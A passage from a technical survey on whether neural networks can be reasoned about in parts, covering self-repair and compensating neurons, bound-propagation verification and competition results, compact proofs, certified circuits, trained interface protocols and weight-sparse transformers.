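These studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several families of models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the total effect is −0.2, the direct effect is −0.5, and the self-repair is 0.3.

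Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms for self-repair and concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

One reason is the final layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the right token's score is 10, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed its output. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

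The second mechanism is erasure. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of the erasure. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary with the text. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

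### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair has one explanation, which an ordinary ablation can't reveal. An ablation only compares the network with a component's signal present and with it gone, so it can't distinguish another component that responds in proportion to the signal from one that switches on when the signal disappears. The researchers therefore changed the signal gradually.

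In one experiment, four chat models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one.

If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, its activation at dose λ is

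a(λ) = m + (λ/2)(a − a′).

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the partner statement. Suppose a = 6 and a′ = 2, so that m = 4. Replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −2, which is further from normal than the partner statement's value. Replacing it with a dataset average of 4.5, known as mean ablation, gives a dose of 0.25. Two researchers who both say they "removed" the neuron may therefore have done quite different things, and the dose also varies between pairs of statements. In real data, the dose from mean ablation averaged close to zero but reached 5.1 in absolute value for some pairs. Some of the noise in earlier studies may come from these uncontrolled doses.

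Next they measured what a later neuron contributes at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how much the right answer's margin fell. This contribution, E, is positive if the neuron supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Within the natural range, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, it roughly follows a straight line:

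E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the neuron's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how strongly and in which direction the neuron responds to the core. A neuron is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

One neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model has own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399 on true statements. The table compares its line with the measurements:

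| Dose λ | Line | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin of the right answer by 0.77. When the core takes its partner's value, this effect disappears, because the neuron was responding to the core all along and its response weakens with the core's signal. Someone who compared only the neuron's effects before and after the damage would see a gain of 0.79 for the right answer and would mistake the neuron for a backup.

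Across the four models, the core could influence 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in each model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range.

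This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line. The test doses lay between doses already used, and a gentle curve through the same three points fitted the test results considerably better than a line did. Also, 68 is the number of reliable slopes, not the number of good fits.

Ahmad and colleagues found that read alignment in the weights goes with a stronger response. Read alignment predicts the ranking of the slopes but not their size, and it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays.

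### The GPT-2 circuit again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They gradually altered two of the three name movers and measured the ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, including five backup heads, followed the law, all by offsetting the change. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886.

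The other negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response. It receives the name movers' output largely through head 10.7, which was also free to change. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers, head 11.10's response became nearly straight, and a line explained 97% of its variation, up from 41%. So a neighbour's response can look irregular just because an intermediary is also responding.

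The two remaining heads, both listed as backups, hardly responded at any dose. It is unclear why they looked like backups in the earlier work.

A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact network can still follow the law. If own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1, the head contributes 0 at full dose, 0.1 when the signal is removed and 0.2 when it is reversed. So finding that some heads are inactive until an ablation doesn't show that they have a switch.

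### What the dose law leaves open

The evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and from the GPT-2 circuit. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues picked candidates whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" or "fake". Compensating neurons without such readable outputs may behave differently. The law also stops holding at the edge of the natural range, where most responses level off, as the Mistral neuron's does.

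They measured each later neuron separately, so their results don't show how much of the total self-repair these responses account for. Their claim to have found the single explanation also goes too far. Layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, but they exchanged activations instead of deleting them, and an exchange need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that normalisation matters for deletions, the case Rushing and Nanda studied.

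### A fixed response or a switch?

If the law holds, a contract can include the dependence. B's contract would assume that A's signal stays in the natural range, and guarantee a contribution of, say, −0.4 − 0.4λ. If A's contract guarantees a direct contribution of 2λ, the two together give 1.6λ − 0.4. We can then predict, without running the ablation, that removing A's signal (taking λ from 1 to 0) should lower the score by 1.6. Self-repair would therefore follow from the two contracts. If somebody replaces B with a component whose slope is −0.1, the predicted loss becomes 1.9.

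However, such contracts may have to name intermediaries, as head 11.10 shows, and account for effects that are not additive. In the Mistral model, slightly disturbing both core neurons together produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to disturbing each one alone.

A component that acts as a switch would be harder to describe with a contract. In a simple example from McGrath and colleagues, the component adds nothing while its neighbour's output is normal and otherwise supplies the entire missing amount. Its contract would have to define "normal" for every way in which the neighbour might change. Tests on ordinary text would miss the compensation because such text would never trigger it. Programs contain similar code, such as exception handlers, but a programmer has written down what triggers it.

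There is also a possibility between these two. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some layers may work like a team with a shared task list, where a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. In support, they found that backup heads also copy names on ordinary text and when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. The heads' condition would then be something like "a name is still needed", which also occurs in an undamaged network. If somebody could identify the signal, a contract could include this condition as easily as the contract of Abs includes a clause for negative numbers. The evidence is mixed, since Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

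Graded doses can distinguish a fixed, proportional response from a switch. When λ falls from 1 to ½, a proportional component moves a quarter of the way to its value at −1, while a switch with a threshold below ½ doesn't move. For the Mistral neuron, the line predicts −0.60 at that dose, while a switch would stay near −0.77. The measurements at the half doses differed from the line by no more than about 2% of the neuron's full range, which rules out a switch there.

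A stronger test would choose components by how much they compensate, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, and then vary whatever they respond to in graded steps. It should also compare their behaviour on unaltered text, where A's output varies naturally. A component whose output never varies with A's on such text, but changes sharply when A is removed, would be a switch. Ahmad and colleagues say that finding a switch would refute their general account, and that their results don't rule one out.

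## Can anything be proved about a network from proofs about its parts?

Verifiers already build such proofs automatically for one kind of property, using a technique called bound propagation. The user chooses a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The verifier computes a range that contains every value each first-layer output can take on those inputs. It then assumes that the second layer's inputs lie within these ranges, computes ranges for that layer's outputs, and continues in the same way to the last layer. If the bottom of the range for the "stop sign" score is above the top of the range for every other score, the verifier has proved that the network classifies every image in the set as a stop sign.

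Each step is a Hoare triple, {values in these ranges} layer {values in those ranges}, and the sequencing rule joins these triples. The tool calculates the assertion between two layers, so nobody has to invent it. A network without residual connections also needs no frame condition, since each layer's output replaces its input.

Bounding each neuron separately can make the output range far too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the first layer copies x into two neurons, h1 and h2, and the second layer outputs h1 − h2. The output is always 0. But the first layer's contract guarantees only that h1 and h2 each lie between −1 and 1, which also allows h1 = 1 and h2 = −1, so the two contracts prove only that the output lies between −2 and 2. Both contracts are true, but the first layer's is too weak, like a contract for Abs that guarantees only a non-negative result. Adding h1 = h2 to the first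 layer's contract makes it possible to prove that the output is always 0.

The loss of precision grows with depth. If h1 and h2 start between −1 and 1 and every layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees, neither number ever exceeds 1.42 in size. But ranges computed separately for each number widen by a factor of 1.41 per layer, and after 20 layers they run from −1,024 to 1,024. Residual connections cause a similar problem. If x lies between −1 and 1 in the residual stream and a later component erases 70% of it, the stream holds x − 0.7x, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Bounding the two terms separately gives a range of −1.7 to 1.7.

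### Keeping relations between neurons

The usual remedy is to bound each neuron by a linear formula in terms of earlier neurons instead of by two fixed numbers. In the example, the formulas are h1 = x and h2 = x, so h1 − h2 = x − x = 0.

Nonlinear steps need an approximation, called a linear relaxation. The most common nonlinear step is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input h between −1 and 1, ReLU(h) is never above the line (h + 1)/2 and never below the line h/2. Now let the second layer output ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), with h1 and h2 still copies of x, so the true answer is again 0. Bounding each ReLU separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for each, and so −1 to 1 for the difference. The lines give tighter bounds, since the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2.

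Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs return x, and if x is negative, both return 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, so one split gives the exact answer. But every neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, just as every conditional statement can double the paths through a program, so tools split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

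The stronger contracts make layers harder to replace. If a contract only gives each neuron its own range, an engineer can replace the first layer with any layer that stays within those ranges, and the proofs about later layers still hold. If the later proofs also rely on h1 = h2, the new layer must satisfy that too. With tools that trace every neuron's formula back to the input, a new first layer changes the formulas for everything after it.

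### How large a network?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these methods reach. Each task in the competition consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. The winner among the thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. A tool that AI agents wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers came second. Four of the benchmarks show how the difficulty varies:

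| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | The answer survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
| Two small transformers for images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer survives changes of up to 1/255 in every input value | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets ten rules, each over stated ranges of sensor readings | 186 of 186 |
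| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety condition holds throughout a bounded set of states | 12 of 12 |

Each proof about VGG-16 covers small variations on one photograph. The proofs that cover every state in a bounded set are about networks more than 30,000 times smaller. Transformers are hard to verify at any size, partly because attention involves more kinds of nonlinearity than ReLU networks do. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind of normalisation. The benchmark leaves out images that an older method could settle easily, so the success rate of 123 out of 200 understates how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image.

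Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200, but the designers had also removed most images for which the property was false, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a tool accepts false properties. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten results that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a reported proof unless somebody else finds a counterexample. Their long-term goal is to require proofs that an independent program can check, as Isabelle and Rocq check proofs about kernels.

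Storing relations between neurons takes a lot of memory. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly, a widely used analysis that tracks these relations, on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier implementation completed in their tests had about 968,000. They did this by computing in advance the parts of the analysis that depend only on the network's layout. Even when the analysis finishes, its bounds may still be too loose to prove anything, and limited computing power is only one reason why most properties concern small neighbourhoods.

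Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that specifications should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation, but that in most cases nobody can define these precisely. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around training examples. They also found that the competition's specification language could not express properties of hidden neurons, so a user could not have written h1 = h2 as a requirement on a layer. Version 2.0 of the language, new this year, can relate several networks.

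### Proofs that use an explanation

Proving how accurate a network is across all inputs, not just near one input, requires a different approach. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing how a network works can make such a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

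The simplest proof is to run the network on every sequence, which takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. Sequences of eight numbers would require 281 trillion runs, so this approach is practical only for very short sequences.

In the trained networks, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 5, 9, 12, 7 the head gives 12 about 41 times as much attention as 9. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

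A compact proof has two parts: a calculation on the network's weights that returns a number, and a theorem that this number is never higher than the true accuracy for any network of the same design. People prove the theorem once, and running the calculation on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The theorem is short compared with the weights, so the length of the calculation measures the length of the proof.

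The calculations treat the network as three parts: how much weight the head gives each position, what it copies from there, and a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head. The longest of the shortcuts relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Roughly, this means two wrong numbers together can't distort the output more than the worse of them could alone. If the network is right on 5, 5, 12, 7 and on 9, 9, 12, 7, and on the other sequences built from 12, 7 and at most one of 5 and 9, it is right on 5, 9, 12, 7. The calculation therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence.

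Shorter calculations avoid going through all the triples. For each pair of largest and last number, they assume that any sufficiently small third number does as much damage as the worst one. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Where mean ablation would use an average, a pessimal ablation replaces what the explanation leaves out with the value that hurts the network most, so the result is a guarantee and not a measurement. They tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

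| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Consider every triple | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid triples, keep shared variables together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Avoid triples, bound each term separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the direct path as far as possible | 2 million | 28.3% |

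For comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

The halving from 70.2% to 34.9% is the h1 − h2 problem again. Suppose a score is the sum of f = y and g = z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum equals z, so it is never below 0. If we find the smallest value of each term separately, we get 0 for f and −10 for g, so the bound is −10, because y is 0 in one calculation and 10 in the other. To fix this, we average g over z, which gives 0.5 − y, and move this average from g to f. Then f becomes 0.5 for either value of y, and g becomes z − 0.5, which is never below −0.5. The bound is now 0, which is exact. In the transformer, a trick of this form doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

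Some proof strategies rely on the explanation that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit this explanation more closely. The bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and unlike scores from ablation experiments, it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts or replacement values.

### Errors that add up

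Gross and colleagues ran into trouble when they simplified the attention head's matrices separately. The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying these matrices together. Multiplying them first and then keeping only the dominant pattern introduces a small error. Simplifying each matrix first also introduces small errors, but the proof has to allow for them combining in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to practically zero.

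When the network runs, the small errors don't build up this way, because they look like noise and mostly don't reinforce each other. But a proof can't rely on that resemblance, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors fail to build up from layer to layer. This difficulty arose in a single attention head with no MLP or layer normalisation. In a network with dozens of layers, the unexplained part of each layer's output would pass through every later layer. Gross and colleagues also never found a shortcut for the copying step, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

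Later work has done more to endorse compact proofs than to extend them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared them with three other ways of explaining networks, including circuits and sparse autoencoders, and judged compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities that make a scientific explanation good. (Jaburi had contributed the text of one of the 2024 proofs.) Some such standard is needed, since they cite two published explanations of how a network performs the same algorithmic task that contradict each other, though both appear valid. Their comparison doesn't extend the proofs to a larger network.

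### Circuits with certificates

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify circuits, which kept agreeing with the network on altered images where most ordinary circuits failed. They give the network and a copy of the circuit the same input and have the tool bound the difference between the two outputs. Computing a separate range for each output would be nearly useless here, because the network and the circuit do much of the same arithmetic. They certify input robustness, meaning that the circuit stays close to the network for every image in an input region, and patching robustness, meaning that it stays close when the other components take any values that images in a patching region produce. They also certify minimality, meaning that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

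Minimality is hard to define because a circuit can break when any one component is removed and still contain a smaller correct circuit. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. For example, a network might have six components that output x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2 and 0, and return the XOR of all six, which always equals x2. The first three components form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a single component that is also correct. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at the three-component circuit and miss the smaller one.

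Hadad and colleagues proved that the search can't stop too early in this way if adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. This holds for a certificate that covers both kinds of robustness if the patching region includes the input region and any combination of values that the components can take separately is also possible together. The theorem doesn't cover every network. For example, the copied neurons h1 and h2 violate the second condition, because each can be 1 or −1 but they can never have opposite values.

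The experiments used image classifiers like those in the competition, for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and the view from a taxiing aircraft. For the taxiing network, certified circuits had 6.8 filters on average, only one more than circuits found by testing on samples, but each took three minutes to find instead of a hundredth of a second. For the small photographs, finding a circuit with certified input robustness took about 50 minutes.

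Each of these checks analyses the whole network together with a second copy of the circuit, so certifying a part takes more computation than certifying the whole, which is the opposite of modular verification. The method only works on networks the verifier can handle, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### The network as one part of a larger system

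A network that can't be divided into parts can still have a contract as a whole. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the basic assume-guarantee rule to a whole network. One proof shows that the rest of the system is safe if the network satisfies an assumption A, and another shows that the network satisfies A. This avoids reasoning about millions of weights and the motion of a vehicle at the same time. The main difficulty they named was finding a suitable A.

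*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes tools for verifying a neural network separately from the system around it. The engineer derives a specification for the network from a safety property of the whole system. A specialised solver proves that the network meets this specification, and a proof assistant handles the argument about the rest of the system. Vehicle, a specification language, connects the two so that both proofs use the same contract.

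This works best when a network has a few inputs with a clear meaning, as ACAS Xu does. A camera supplies thousands of pixel values, and no formula specifies which images show a car 20 metres ahead. One of the competition's benchmarks addresses this by adding a second network, which turns a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle. The tool then has to prove that the network under test recovers roughly the right distance from every picture in a small range of these five numbers. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted twelve. A proof covers only pictures the second network can generate, which may differ from real camera images.

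*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) accepts weaker evidence for parts that cannot be proved. Its example is an automatic braking system that uses the median reading of three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned network, has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, so is the median, however wrong the camera is. A proof in Lean can therefore cover all the conditions in which both guarantees apply, without any assumption about the network.

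The remaining conditions need testing in simulation. Suppose the proof covers 80% of driving situations and the engineers can run 3,000 simulated drives. If they spread the drives over all situations and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the system fails in at most about 0.1% of drives. If they instead run all 3,000 in the other 20% of situations and see no failure, the 0.1% bound applies to that 20%, so the bound for all drives is about 0.02%. In two case studies, the braking system and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

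Such guarantees have to be probabilistic because engineers can run the network and simulate traffic, but have no formula for either that is simple enough to reason about. The guarantees therefore describe a distribution of simulated drives. They can be combined if the drives are the same. If two contracts each hold in 99% of those drives, both hold together in at least 98%, whether or not their failures are related. But a new controller may steer the car into situations that the camera tests rarely included, and then the old figure for the camera no longer applies, even if the camera is unchanged.

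### Estimates in place of proofs

For a network's internals, Gross and colleagues suggest considering a typical case instead of the worst case. They cite 2022 work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on formalising the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. This gives a heuristic estimate, which comes from reasoning about the mechanism, as a proof does, but can be wrong.

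If a network has 100 error terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and answers correctly as long as their sum stays below 0.5, a worst-case proof fails because the sum could be 1. But if the signs are independent and equally likely, the sum is typically about 0.1 in size, and the chance that it reaches 0.5 is less than one in a million. Confirming so small a chance by testing would take millions of samples, while the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Such estimates would also be easy to combine if each part's contract gave the mean and variance of its error instead of a range, because the means add, and so do the variances when the parts are independent.

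Presuming independence can make an estimate too low or too high. If all 100 errors have a common cause, they may all have the same sign, and then the sum really is 1. For h1 − h2, the presumption gives a typical difference of about 0.8, although the true difference is 0. Adding the fact that h1 = h2 corrects the estimate, just as it repairs the proof. Unlike with a proof, we need to know only the relations that matter and don't have to justify the absence of the others, but we get no warning when we have missed one.

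Trained networks probably contain many such relations. In the dose experiments, most of the later neurons that responded to the altered signal opposed it, and an estimate that assumed independence would miss this. Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic estimates only as future work and did not test them on their transformers.

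## Can networks be trained so that their parts keep a contract?

So far, researchers have trained a network first and then looked for something like a contract inside it. Programmers can write the contract first and then the code to meet it, and engineers can do the same with networks by publishing an interface and training each network to use it.

Bagheri calls such an interface a neural interoperability protocol. It fixes four things before anyone trains a network:

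- the packet space, which is the set of vectors that may cross the boundary, for example all lists of four numbers
- the point in the computation where a network sends or receives a packet
- the meaning of packets, given as a set Z_s of valid packets for each meaning s
- the duties of the sender and the receiver

Producer conformance requires the sender to send only packets from the right set. Strong consumer conformance requires the receiver to answer correctly for every packet in Z_s and every later input c.

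Suppose the meanings are the numbers 0 to 3, and a packet is valid for s if its largest entry is in position s, counting from 0. A sender whose input means 2 may send (0, 0, 1, 0) or (−3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2). If the receiver's job is to compute (s + c) mod 4, it must output 1 for both packets when c = 3.

A sender and receiver that both conform to the protocol always work together. This is Hoare's sequencing rule, with "the packet is in Z_s" as the assertion between the two commands. The result follows from the definitions alone, so it doesn't show whether training ever produces a conforming network. Some protocols are impossible to satisfy. For example, no receiver can conform if one packet is valid for two meanings that need different answers.

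### Training to a protocol

In Bagheri's first task, networks had to look up a stored item, with 192 possible cases. The networks were two-block transformers with a stream of 16 numbers, and they passed the relevant information through a packet of four numbers. Training added a second loss to the usual one for wrong answers, and this loss was lower when a fixed public formula could decode the packets. No network had access to another's weights or packets during training.

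To test a pair, Bagheri replaced the receiver's own packet with one from the other network, without any map between the two networks. Recovery is 1 if the receiver is as confident in the right answer as on its own intact input, and 0 if it is only as confident as on a corrupted input. Average recovery was 0.976, and it fell to 0.007 when the sender's input was corrupted. Networks trained without the second loss did the task just as well and had packets of the same size, but recovery was about 0.25 whether or not the sender's input was corrupted, so the receiver could not use the information about the input in the other network's packet.

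In another retrieval task, four networks learned from the answers alone, and four also learned the public meaning of packets. Each network was 100% accurate on its own. When networks in the same group exchanged packets, accuracy was 36% in the first group, where guessing gives 25%, and 100% in the second.

Maps fitted after training, as in stitching, did about as well as the protocol. But fitting a map requires activations from existing networks, whereas an engineer can train a new network to a protocol without seeing the old ones. Bagheri tested this by fixing the protocol and then training later groups of networks. On pictures of simple shapes, recovery between ten earlier and ten later networks was at least 0.998 in both directions.

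Two further tasks checked that the receiver computes with the packet. In one, the sender gets two numbers, such as 3 and 2, and sends the remainder of their sum after division by 4, which is 1. The receiver then gets a third number, such as 3, and must answer 0. The sender never sees the third number, so it can't send the answer. Recovery across 2,450 pairs was 0.838, against 0.049 for corrupted packets. In the other task, the sender stores four facts in a packet of 64 numbers before the question is asked. The mean squared error was 0.0085 with intact packets and 0.2995 with corrupted ones. Exchanges between 30 earlier and 30 later networks worked equally well.

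Photographs were harder. Ten networks of one design (ResNet) and ten later ones of another (ConvNeXt) exchanged packets of 128 numbers. Bagheri compared the results with an ideal receiver that reads the sender's packet by the public formula, and had decided beforehand to accept an average shortfall of up to 0.03. The shortfalls were 0.021 and 0.019, though the worst pair slightly exceeded the limit. In a separate group of eight networks, the comparison was with the receiver's own packets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction:

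| Receiver | With its own packets | With the other design's packets |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.485 | 0.361 |
| ResNet | 0.388 | 0.473 |

Each receiver scored nearly as high as the sender's design does by itself, so packet quality probably matters more than the change of receiver. An engineer who replaced the front half of a ConvNeXt with a ResNet's would still have a working network, but a worse one. Scores this low also mean the senders often send packets with a wrong or uncertain meaning, so they are far from producer conformance.

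### What the protocol left out

Bagheri also tested whether networks come to agree on information that the protocol omits. Each input had four properties, each with four possible values. The receiver learned which property to report only after the packet had arrived, so the sender had to include all four. When the protocol fixed the meaning of three, receivers reported those correctly 95% of the time after an exchange, but the fourth only 26% of the time, about chance.

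The fourth property was still in the packet. A simple detector trained on one network's packets identified it almost perfectly, but was right only 25% of the time on another network's packets. Each network encoded the property differently, so training on the same task didn't produce a common format, even for information that every network needed.

The protocol also has to define the boundary by its role. Defining it as "after the second block" worked in two-block networks, but in four-block networks average recovery was only 0.685 even when a network got its own packet back. Defining it as the final state at the question's position fixed this.

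### Why strong conformance is unproved

All these exchanges used packets that trained networks produce, whereas strong conformance covers every valid packet. In one retrieval task, receivers were always right on other networks' packets but only 93.75% accurate on plain ones such as (0, 0, 1, 0). In the task with four stored facts, Bagheri changed the part of each packet that the public formula ignores. Swapping this part between networks made no difference, but replacing it with random numbers tripled the error.

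Bagheri doesn't count these as violations, since nobody has established that the altered packets are valid. The main weakness of these protocols as contracts is that they provide no complete test for whether a packet is in Z_s, whereas a programmer can check a precondition such as x > 0. If somebody wrote Z_s as a formula, verifiers that use bound propagation could attempt a proof. Some of the retrieval networks have only 2,816 parameters, and these tools do well at that size on networks simpler than transformers.

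One researcher also trained all the networks, using a coordinated recipe. This is a weaker test than having strangers implement a software interface from its documentation alone.

### Earlier shared formats

The idea of training parts to fit together is older than Bagheri's work. In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020), Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari split networks into a feature extractor and a task head, and trained them so that extractors and heads from different tasks could be combined without further training. They hoped to build a large library of such parts. Niccolò Biondi and colleagues later gave networks fixed geometric targets so that a new model's features would remain compatible with an old one's. Bagheri credits this earlier work with direct exchange and with adding later components, and claims only the explicit duties and the tests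 of those duties as new.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) proposes describing each input by its similarity to a shared set of reference inputs, called anchors. Suppose one network represents an image as (1, 0) and an anchor as (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a second network has the same representations rotated by 90 degrees, the vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their similarity is still 0.6. The two networks therefore share a description of the image without anyone training a map between them, as long as their representations differ only in ways that preserve angles, but the method doesn't specify what either network must guarantee.

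### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also limit how many components interact without specifying what each component means. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

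They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, including the nine that the circuit uses, so a frame condition would have to cover only the other 32.

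Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the signal. For example, two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit had revealed its assumption that the list is short.

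However, these circuits may not show what the whole model does. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's real computation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on ordinary text instead of on chosen tasks. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for where the removal mattered, and restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover at most 25%. On fresh text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had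 such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps a good deal, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such rule.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Making a model sparser at a fixed size worsens its predictions, while making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge a year later. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports training models with about 416 million weights, but even the sparsest had roughly 42 million nonzero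 weights, or 10%.

### Networks compiled from programs

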